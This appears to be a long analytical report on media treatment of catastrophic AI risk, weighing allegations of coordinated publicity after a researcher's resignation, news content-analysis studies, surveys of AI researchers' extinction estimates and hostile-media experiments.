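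Thayer's evidence about money comes from the website of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn on his donations. The fund says it recommended more than $2.5 million for one of the three groups, $516,000 for another and $2 million for an affiliate of the third. Tallinn is also an investor in Anthropic. These connections are real but less of a coincidence than Thayer suggests, because a few donors fund a large part of the work on AI risk, so any three groups in the field are quite likely to share one. The 15 minutes are slightly stronger evidence, because Coxon's account had been almost dormant. Still, people who work on AI risk for a living could have seen the Journal's article and looked for him.

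Lambert's explanation doesn't involve a conspiracy. He suspects that Coxon told safety groups of his plan beforehand, perhaps in group chats that morning, and asked them to spread the word. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and considers it normal practice. His account of the group chats is a guess, though it assumes little. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out on the same day, which made the affair look more polished than it may have been. Lambert's best argument is that nobody involved seems to have expected such a large audience.

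The most specific allegation came on 24 September, when the technology publication Pirate Wires wrote on X that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. One unnamed source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Pirate Wires said this contradicted Coxon's insistence that he was not working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

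Coxon's reported denial came two weeks before the allegation. On Fox, Baier asked him whether he had coordinated his resignation with any third party, and he said no. That answer could be true if the firm began to help only after the requests arrived, since many people who suddenly become famous need help with scheduling. But if the firm booked Soares because it knew the resignation was coming, somebody had told it, and Coxon's answer looks misleading at best. The anonymous sources' accounts are consistent with both possibilities. Proof that Coxon lied would be a good reason to trust him less, but it would not make Hubinger's statement less credible.

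Goertzel says Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to one organisation's reading of tax filings, Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme run by Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Goertzel infers that Coxon feared AI before he worked on it, joined the companies to change them from inside, and timed his exit for effect, with help from a network of people experienced in handling the press. He admits that the exact sum is "online gossip" and that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

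If the dates are right, any story that presents Coxon as a programmer with no earlier concern about AI who suddenly became frightened is wrong. The dates also affect how much weight his testimony deserves. Effective altruist career advisers have for years encouraged people who worry about AI to take jobs at the leading companies. When such people report that many of their colleagues are frightened, part of the explanation may be that frightened people applied. Reporters should have told readers this. But Goertzel has much less evidence that anyone orchestrated Coxon's week in September 2026 than he has about Coxon's background, since a scholarship in 2022 can show at most what Coxon cared about then.

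### Money behind the backlash, and behind the reporting

Tyler Johnston had the same suspicion about Coxon's critics. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets by keyword, picked out dozens of accounts that were attacking safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". Posts making each attack spiked just after the resignation. Some of the busiest accounts were tied to Andreessen Horowitz, political groups that the AI industry supports, All-In and the White House. Around the same time, Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

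This shows that people with money or power at stake helped to spread the attacks. It is weaker evidence that anyone coordinated them. Everybody who writes about AI was posting about Coxon that week, so a spike would be expected with or without a plan. Johnston also chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his collection can't be used to estimate what share of the criticism came from industry. He reports that several of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype. His findings are about as strong as Thayer's, since both men found shared interests and quick reactions. Anyone who accepts one set of findings as proof of a campaign should accept the other.

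Safety advocates also organise publicity openly. *A secret AI framework won't work*, published in Transformer the month before Coxon resigned, pointed readers to the publication's own report on an "influencer bootcamp" meant to test whether TikTok creators could make existential risk mainstream. Trying to persuade the public is not sinister, but people who run a bootcamp for it should expect questions about who funds it.

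The question is more sensitive when the money goes to journalists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where Hashim worked, trains reporters and places them in newsrooms. Its 2025 programme offered a $50,000 stipend and nine months at an outlet such as Time, The Guardian or Bloomberg. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, which a Tarbell employee wrote for effective altruists, says that journalism could "helpfully steer AI development" and that grantmakers valued one more AI journalist above one more safety researcher. It lists among journalism's successes the Financial Times essay on "God-like AI", which reportedly helped to create the political will for a British government taskforce. People who already suspect a campaign could quote these statements as support.

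The employee's other examples weaken that suspicion. They include investigations into sexual images of children on an AI platform and into OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements, and a reporter could pursue either without believing that AI threatens human extinction. The employee also warned people who only wanted to broadcast their conclusions that journalism might not suit them. Time was among the host newsrooms and later interviewed Coxon, but that doesn't mean a fellow was involved in the interview. A critic would have to compare fellows' articles with their colleagues' articles on the same subjects to show that the stipends bias coverage.

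OpenAI bought TBPN, a programme that discusses the company, for a price that would have paid for two thousand Tarbell stipends. The sums don't measure influence, since a reporter at Time may matter more than a podcast for investors. Articles by Tarbell fellows should disclose who paid the writer, and TBPN should disclose just as clearly that OpenAI owns it.

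## What studies of news content show

Metz's 2021 article, Marche's book review and the podcasts about Coxon became well known because they angered people, so they don't show how often journalists dismiss catastrophic AI risk. To measure that, researchers need a content analysis, in which they choose the articles before knowing their contents.

### From articles to numbers

Researchers might start with everything three newspapers published about AI in one year. They code all of it, or a random sample, using a codebook, which is a list of questions with fixed answers and rules for awkward cases. "Does this article give any reason why people might lose control of AI?" is a much better question than "Is this article unfair to safety advocates?", which each coder would answer differently. At least two coders separately code some of the same articles to check whether the answers depend on who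 is reading.

Percentage agreement between coders is misleading when a feature is rare. If two coders each independently labeled 8% of articles dismissive at random, they would agree on about 85% of articles, since both would usually say no. Many researchers therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). Alpha is 1 when coders always agree and about 0 when they label at random.

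Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students practised with the codebook together and then coded 40 features of the articles. Their alpha, a measure of agreement between coders, was generally above 0.80. This means that they applied the rules consistently, but coders can also agree when they share a mistaken rule.

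Larger studies cover thousands of articles, so researchers often have a language model code the articles and test it on a sample that people have coded. The test can measure recall, the share of true cases that the model flags, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are true.

### How much coverage extinction gets

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o found at least one harm or risk in 16,312 of them, summarised each one and sorted the summaries into categories. The table shows the share of those articles that mentioned each kind of harm. An article can count in several rows.

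| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abuse images and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilisation | 7.2% |
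| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential row covers about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the articles about AI. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press cared more about present harms than about superintelligence. This is evidence against Weiss-Blatt's description of a press flooded with doomsday scenarios. Critics who think talk of extinction distracts from the damage done by data centres could point out that existential risk got nearly four times as much attention as the environment, but these figures can't show that one subject displaced the other.

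The existential figure is probably a little high. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of the summaries by hand, with an alpha of 0.97, and put 38 of them in the existential category. GPT-4o found 36 of the 38 but added about 12 that didn't belong. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, the true share would be nearer 6%. The instructions in the paper's appendix also mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI, which is the definition of a different category. The model seems to have relied on the category's name, since it found nearly all the true cases, but the mistake may explain some of the false positives.

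Existential risk came up most in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, compared with 6.7% in North America, and least in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more than left-leaning ones, by 9.1% to 6.8%. The figure for right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand was 23.1%, but the sample contained very few of their articles. The small difference between left and right fits Kagan-Kans's complaint that left-wing magazines don't take advanced AI seriously, but the figures include mentions that mock the danger.

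The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they had listed, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared. The sample therefore probably underrepresents paywalled newspapers, including several at the centre of the best-known disputes.

The same team looked more closely at politics in a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They used 12,385 articles from six countries, and every article reported some harm. This time they took their categories from a widely used catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. The category covering AI safety, failures and limitations appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones.

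Those percentages are little help in measuring coverage of extinction, because the category includes both chatbots with weak guardrails and human extinction. GPT-4o matched the human coders perfectly on this category in a test, but accurate coding cannot separate risks that the codebook groups together. When Allaham and colleagues read examples from American outlets, they found that left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. They did not count the two themes separately. The result agrees with their first study, but this is weak confirmation because both studies used the same model and covered the same months.

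### More danger after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. The study used 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842.

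A program labelled the sentences about AI by the kind of situation they described, such as a warning or a risk. Between the earlier and later periods, warnings became three times as common relative to everything else, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related sentence rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other judged that it was in 31% and 67.5%.

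AI was the threat in about two-thirds of the later sentences about danger, but this does not mean that two-thirds of the coverage was alarming. Much of the increase came from coverage of particular abuses, such as fraud. Some may also have come from a change in the mix of outlets. Only about 1% of Fox News's articles in the sample were from before the launch, and the five Indian sites had published very little by then, so the later period combines outlets that were largely absent earlier with others that may have changed their tone.

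Another finding bears more directly on extinction. The share of danger-related sentences that were about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. The readers judged each sentence on its own, though, so a journalist may have explained the danger in the next one.

Even a real rise in alarm may have little to do with AI, because newspapers are gloomy about most subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) tested this with 12,924 articles from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. (Andrew Piper, of McGill University, is not the journalist Kelsey Piper.) About 4,000 of the articles had turned up in a search for AI but were mainly about something else, and these served as a baseline. In North America, articles about AI were less likely to be negative than the baseline articles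 (33.1% compared with 40.8%), but more likely to be negative than articles about AI elsewhere (below 15%).

Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those from other regions. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after they controlled for negative tone. That adjustment may remove too much, since an article can have a negative tone precisely because it warns about AI. The comparison with other news is more convincing, and any study of dismissal needs a similar one. If reporters are equally dismissive of other disasters that haven't happened yet, safety advocates are seeing a general habit of journalism rather than a prejudice against them.

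### Volume and treatment

These counts measure how often news coverage mentions a danger, but they don't measure whether journalists dismiss it, which is the safety advocates' complaint. A newspaper could mention extinction every day and dismiss it each time, so the advocates can be right about how journalists treat the risk while Weiss-Blatt is right about how much they cover it.

Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles from three American newspapers and found that only a few raised a threat to humanity's existence. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and usually in criticism of unrealistic visions and hype. That sounds like the dismissal that Hashim described, but the articles came out before ChatGPT, and the criticism may have included reasons. The coders didn't record whether it did. They recorded whether an article stressed AI's benefits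 or its drawbacks, but an article that stresses the drawbacks can still dismiss the risk of extinction.

The researchers recorded whom journalists quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. Part of that gap must come from the choice of subject, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the people who made the product. Activists appeared in only eight articles.

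Rasmus Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British coverage in which nearly 60% of articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. Yet technologists have told him privately that the press is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. Most of the research he cites is older than ChatGPT, but it suggests that newspapers seldom explained extinction risk partly because most of their articles about AI were business news.

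Journalists who take the danger seriously may still not explain it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. All three often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Readers can learn from such a comparison how frightened somebody is, but not why a machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, since the reasons for fearing a bomb are different. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study, complains that journalists presented AI as inevitable and gave too little room to people who want to resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide halt, could make the same complaint.

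### When the researcher thinks the danger is a myth

Andrea Horváthová's master's thesis at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), dealt specifically with existential risk. She searched British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's launch, found 423 articles, and kept 196 after removing false matches. Most of the 196 mentioned existential risk only in passing. The articles ranged from supportive to critical, but she did not count how many took each view. Her definition of existential risk was broad enough to include autonomous weapons, so fewer than 196 were about extinction.

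She then analysed five articles closely, including a Guardian essay that Marche wrote two years before his book review and that called such fears "silly" and a distraction. She draws on scholars who study the myths that grow up around new technologies and sometimes help companies attract investors. According to one account she uses, critics help to build the myth of AI just as believers do. It is therefore hard to think of an article that would have counted against her interpretation. An alarming article in the Daily Mail supports it, and so does Marche's attack on alarm, since he ends by calling AI an "alien" that its own engineers don't fully understand.

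Her premise also affects what she counts as a fault. The Independent reported a statement by AI researchers and executives that compared the risk from AI to nuclear war. Horváthová objects that the newspaper quoted industry figures without questioning their intentions. A safety advocate might object that it didn't ask them for their reasons. As coders, the two could agree perfectly that the report was uncritical. But a paragraph about the executives' financial interests would satisfy Horváthová, while the safety advocate would see it as motive attribution.

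Horváthová describes her politics as left-wing, says she opposes the focus on distant outcomes, and explains that she chose the topic because she had noticed the press dwelling on the apocalypse. Her most useful finding is that only a small part of each of the five articles was about how a catastrophe would happen. The writers tended to quote somebody important on the danger and then change the subject. The finding is more credible because it helps people she disagrees with. Five articles are far too few to generalise from, especially as she picked them for variety, but the finding fits the passing mentions she saw in the larger set.

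Horváthová also cites Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins's study of British headlines from the first five months of 2023. They classified 248 headlines (37%) under "impending danger", more than under any other theme. Together, the two studies suggest that the press in that period reported danger more readily than it explained it, although neither measured explanation directly.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 articles in one country mention the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. (All the numbers here are invented.) In 80, the writer dismisses the idea without giving a reason. In another 120, the writer gives a reason for or against it, and the remaining 800 only mention it.

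Suppose that 80 of 1,000 articles on catastrophic AI risk in one country dismiss the idea without giving a reason, and that 600 of 1,000 do so in another. An angry reader in either country could publish a list of 20 fair examples. The two lists would look the same, although such dismissals are more than seven times as common in the second country. Each list shows only that at least 20 such articles exist, and even a list of 80 could come from either country.

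A coder could tell the two countries apart from a random sample of 100 articles from each. The coder would expect about 8 dismissive articles from the first country, rarely fewer than 3 or more than 13, and about 60 from the second.

Even with the right numbers, people could still disagree about the first country. An editor could say that only 8% of articles dismiss the danger, and a safety advocate could say that 88% never engage with it. The result also depends on readership. If the 80 dismissive articles had 50,000 readers each and the other 920 had 2,000 each, dismissive articles would make up about 68% of everything people read on the subject. A safety advocate who complained that readers often encounter dismissal would then be right, even though few articles were dismissive.

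### The missing study

To measure how common dismissal is, researchers would need a random sample of articles that mention extinction or loss of control, drawn from a fixed list of outlets that includes paywalled newspapers. They would distinguish news, opinion and reviews, and code headlines separately from the text. For each article, coders would record whether the writer engaged with the argument or instead cited the motives or associations of the people making it. They would also record who was quoted and, if possible, how many people read the article. Pairing a coder who fears AI with one who thinks the fear is overblown would make their agreement less likely to reflect a shared premise. A second sample of articles about another disputed danger, such as engineered pandemics, would provide a baseline.

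None of the studies described here did this, and nobody else seems to have. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI at all. None of the available samples runs past October 2024. They cover most of the period Hashim complained about but miss September 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction.

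Researchers couldn't simply reuse the 1,180 or so articles that GPT-4o flagged in the 27-country study. The model was used to find articles that reported a harm, so it may have missed a column arguing that extinction is nonsense, which is the kind of article that matters here. Researchers also couldn't leave all the coding to a model. In the invented first country, a model that caught 90% of the dismissive articles and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 118 articles, 46 of them wrongly. People would have to read the articles, and at ten minutes each, 1,000 articles would take two coders about a month of full-time work.

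## Surveys of AI researchers: is the concern a fringe belief?

Critics who call the fear of AI a cult belief imply that few experts share it, and a survey can test that.

Two 2024 surveys of AI researchers seem to disagree. In one, over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something about as bad, at 10% or more. In the other, about 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Safety advocates like to quote the first survey, while their critics like to quote the second.

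### The AI Impacts surveys

People have been polling experts on AI risk for over a decade. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, partly because some people feared superintelligent AI while others considered it science fiction. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they report that the experts gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity, though "bad" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction.

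AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began a larger series of surveys in 2016. It invites people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals to take part. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The best-known question is how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of her methods, gives two other versions. One covers only disasters that result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the other sets a limit of 100 years. Each respondent gets one of the three at random. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general and 100-year versions and 10%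 for the version about control, meaning that half the respondents to each version gave at least that figure.

The 10% median is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a disaster and can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median was twice as high among researchers asked the narrower question, perhaps because its wording brought a particular kind of failure to mind. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but the doubling shows that these estimates are rough.

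Wording made a bigger difference elsewhere in the same survey. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close.

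The median also hides a lot of disagreement. Answers to the general question ran from 0% to 100%, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out, and the mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. (The same paper put the question to 241 language models. They learned from what people write, so they are not a second panel of experts.)

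Alexander's figure of "over half" giving at least a 10% chance comes from the 2024 round. He cited it in his reply to the hype explanation, and he thinks the number would be higher today. He may be right, but "over half" is not necessarily an increase from 2023, when between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. Alexander doesn't say which version his figure comes from. The 51.4% must come from the version about control, since its median answer was 10%.

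He also reports that 72% wanted AI safety research to have more priority. The trend is clearer here. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted this, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. But it defined AI safety broadly enough to include making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", which someone can want without thinking about extinction.

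### The survey behind the 3%

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London objected to asking researchers for predictions. They thought that demanding probabilities treats researchers as prophets and conceals how varied and uncertain their opinions are, so they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

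| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading venues | 99,516 authors of AI papers posted online |
| Replies analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | About 4% |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Question | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | What one thing worries you most? |
| Result | Median of 5% or 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |

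(The London paper gives its response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey.)

The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk (3.4%) ranked below hype (5.1%).

Nature covered the result on 21 April 2026 under the headline "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" Intelligibberish, a small website, then wrote about Nature's article under the title *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). That title is wrong, because the 3% are only those who worry about existential risk more than anything else. Environmental damage was the chief worry of 1.3% and bias of 4.5%, but that doesn't mean the other 95% of AI researchers don't care about bias.

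The categories also separate answers that safety advocates would group together. "Alignment and control" has 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0%, "safety" 1.6% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. The sample answer for "disempowerment" expresses a fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grow more capable, which is close to the outcome AI Impacts asks about. Adding these four to the 3.4% for existential risk gives 12%, or a little less if some answers count twice. That total is too high, since some people who mention alignment mean ordinary mistakes, so the fair figure is between 3.4% and 12%. But combining related categories raises the totals for other worries too. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of bad or careless use, so existential risk doesn't come first however the answers are grouped.

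The 3.4% also doesn't measure fear of catastrophe in general. When Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) asked AI leaders in private which risk worried them most, almost all named someone using AI to help make a deadly pathogen. The London team would presumably have classed that answer as malicious use. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the study counted a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, and a bad series of cyberattacks might cost that much without killing anyone.

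In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the researcher who did most of the sorting calls the 3% a "clear corrective to the media hype" about existential risk. That would be right only if the press dwelt on extinction much more than researchers do. But in the 27-country study of news coverage, fewer than 3% of articles about AI mentioned existential risk. The similarity between the two percentages is a coincidence, since a mention in an article is different from a person's chief worry, but they give no support to the idea that the press is far more preoccupied with extinction than researchers are.

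### How one person can give both answers

Suppose a researcher who builds video-generation software thinks there is a 10% chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity or takes permanent control of it. She is also nearly certain that fake videos will distort the next election, and it bothers her that her work makes them easier to produce. She could honestly answer "10%" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, and "fake videos" when the London team asks what worries her most. If every AI researcher were like her, the first survey would report that 100% of them see at least a 10% chance of disaster, and the second would report that 0% name it as their top worry.

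A sceptic could reply that nobody who really believed in a 10% chance of everyone dying would worry more about fake videos, so she must have made up the 10% on the spot. This objection has some merit. People often worry more about what is near than about what is worst (rent troubles many of them more than nuclear war does), but 10% is a high probability for something so terrible. The London result is a good reason to treat the percentages as loose guesses rather than convictions that people live by.

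Many respondents in both surveys had mixed feelings about AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of the London respondents, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as much of each, and 9% saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025).

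Tech Brew also noted that the London team had finished before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Opinion may have shifted considerably since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. People can want that for many reasons, including concern about jobs.

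### Who chooses to answer

The 2023 round made headlines in January 2024, most of them about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The criticism came soon afterwards, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. (The line under that headline is milder and says only that the survey "may have been biased".)

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers. She suspected that surveys like this attract junior people and people eager to be heard, and complained that AI Impacts had invited nobody from the main conferences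 on AI ethics. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary on an effective altruism forum, similarly suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey.

Grace replies that respondents couldn't easily have known what was in the survey, since the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had hardly considered the subject seem unlikely to have filled in a survey to spread alarm about it.

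This doesn't rule out bias, and Dietterich, a sceptic, did stay away because of his opinions. But about half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. Even if researchers with that opinion were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up a quarter of the people invited, which is too many to call fringe. In the most extreme case, where everyone who didn't respond thinks the risk is zero, they would still make up about 7%, or nearly 1,400 authors from the leading venues, which might just about count as fringe.

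Self-selection can have a much larger effect than anything visible here. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had come to hear about AI risk at Harvard, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The wording and date differed a little from those of the AI Impacts survey, but the attendees answered very differently from its respondents.

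Grace also criticises the London survey for its 4% response rate and for apparently leaving out a fifth of the completed replies. The first criticism is fair, but the exclusions are less suspicious because the London team used only replies from people who had ticked a box consenting to take part.

### What the questions suggest

Dietterich also objects that some questions told people to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that can outdo humans at every task. Not every researcher accepts this assumption, and he thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. He is right that a journalist should report the assumption along with the answer. But the three extinction questions don't include that assumption.

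Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He says it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how extinction would happen. This makes the answers hard to interpret, since two people who both write 5% may be thinking of different disasters. But a respondent who can't think of any way for AI to cause extinction is free to write 0%.

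The most worrying evidence on wording comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses. They first told people the odds of some rare events, such as the one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. A fall of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million, and the argument that the concern is not a fringe belief would fail.

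Grace answers that researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that someone who means a tiny number would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That addresses clumsy rounding, but not the possibility that the examples changed how people thought about the question. Her better argument is that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures, although they had had more time to compare it with other unlikely disasters. The obvious next step is to try the lightning version on AI researchers.

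She also concedes that the questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. Nobody can say how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, so a newspaper that reports a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity claims more than the survey found.

### Money from effective altruism

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers told Scientific American that the funding may have shaped its survey questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt said that people in AI were reconsidering whether to let effective altruism "set the agenda".

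Grace told the magazine that she could "probably denounce EA or something", and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. In the FAQ she says that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone. But it may be easy to fund because the funders like the results. Her stronger argument is that much of the money pays respondents, to bring in people who don't care about the topic. It would be strange to spend $100,000 reducing a bias that she secretly wanted.

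Funders can influence whom a survey invites and what it asks, but not how 2,778 people answer. AI Impacts publishes its questions and describes whom it invited, so critics can check both. They should examine the London survey in the same way. Its team had no tie to effective altruism, but it did have an opinion. The paper describes the concerns of AI safety as "long-term, speculative risks", and Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote it, is the scholar from whom Philip Ball borrowed the word "smokescreen". That is a reason to look closely at the 51 categories, but not to discard the answers.

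### Why experts disagree

Researchers disagree partly about the first step of the argument, that AI will surpass people at all. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the chief worry of 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed, while hype was the chief worry of 2% and 10% respectively. The paper also cites a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them might answer differently now that an AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

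Severin Field looked for another explanation in a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, which underlies the third step of the argument. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

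People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so sceptics' unfamiliarity with the safety argument may be a result of their scepticism rather than its cause. The AI Impacts result also counts against the idea that ignorance explains most of the disagreement, because people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

Field's finding is useful to reporters. If most AI experts don't know a central idea in the case for catastrophic risk, a reporter who calls one for comment may get a confident dismissal from someone who has never considered it. The reporter can check by asking whether the expert is familiar with the idea.

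Given the surveys, journalists have little excuse for calling the belief fringe. But the surveys give them no more reason to think it is true. Dietterich says most respondents were probably not "performing a careful risk analysis", and Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates. She argues that the question is still worth asking because people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried, and if that had been so, the public would have had good reason to relax. A news story could accurately say that many AI researchers see a serious chance of disaster, though most of them name something else as their chief worry.

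## Experiments on perceived media bias and on distraction

Psychology experiments since the 1980s partly support the idea that people with a cause always think the press is against them. This idea gives editors an easy answer to complaints that the press dismisses catastrophic AI risk. Other experiments have found weaker support for a claim that safety advocates dislike, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does.

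### One broadcast, three audiences

In September 1982, just after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, a Lebanese militia massacred Palestinian civilians in two refugee camps. American television news programs covered the killings and discussed how far Israel was responsible. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 36 minutes of this coverage to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab, and 49 neutral or mixed. Most of the students watched in small groups that included all three kinds.

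Afterwards the students rated the programmes from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. They also estimated how many references to Israel had been favourable or unfavourable, and how neutral viewers would react.

| | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Favourable references to Israel | 16% | 19% | 42% |
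| Unfavourable references to Israel | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would think worse of Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought that the same tape favoured the other. They also thought that the editors' personal views were opposed to their own.

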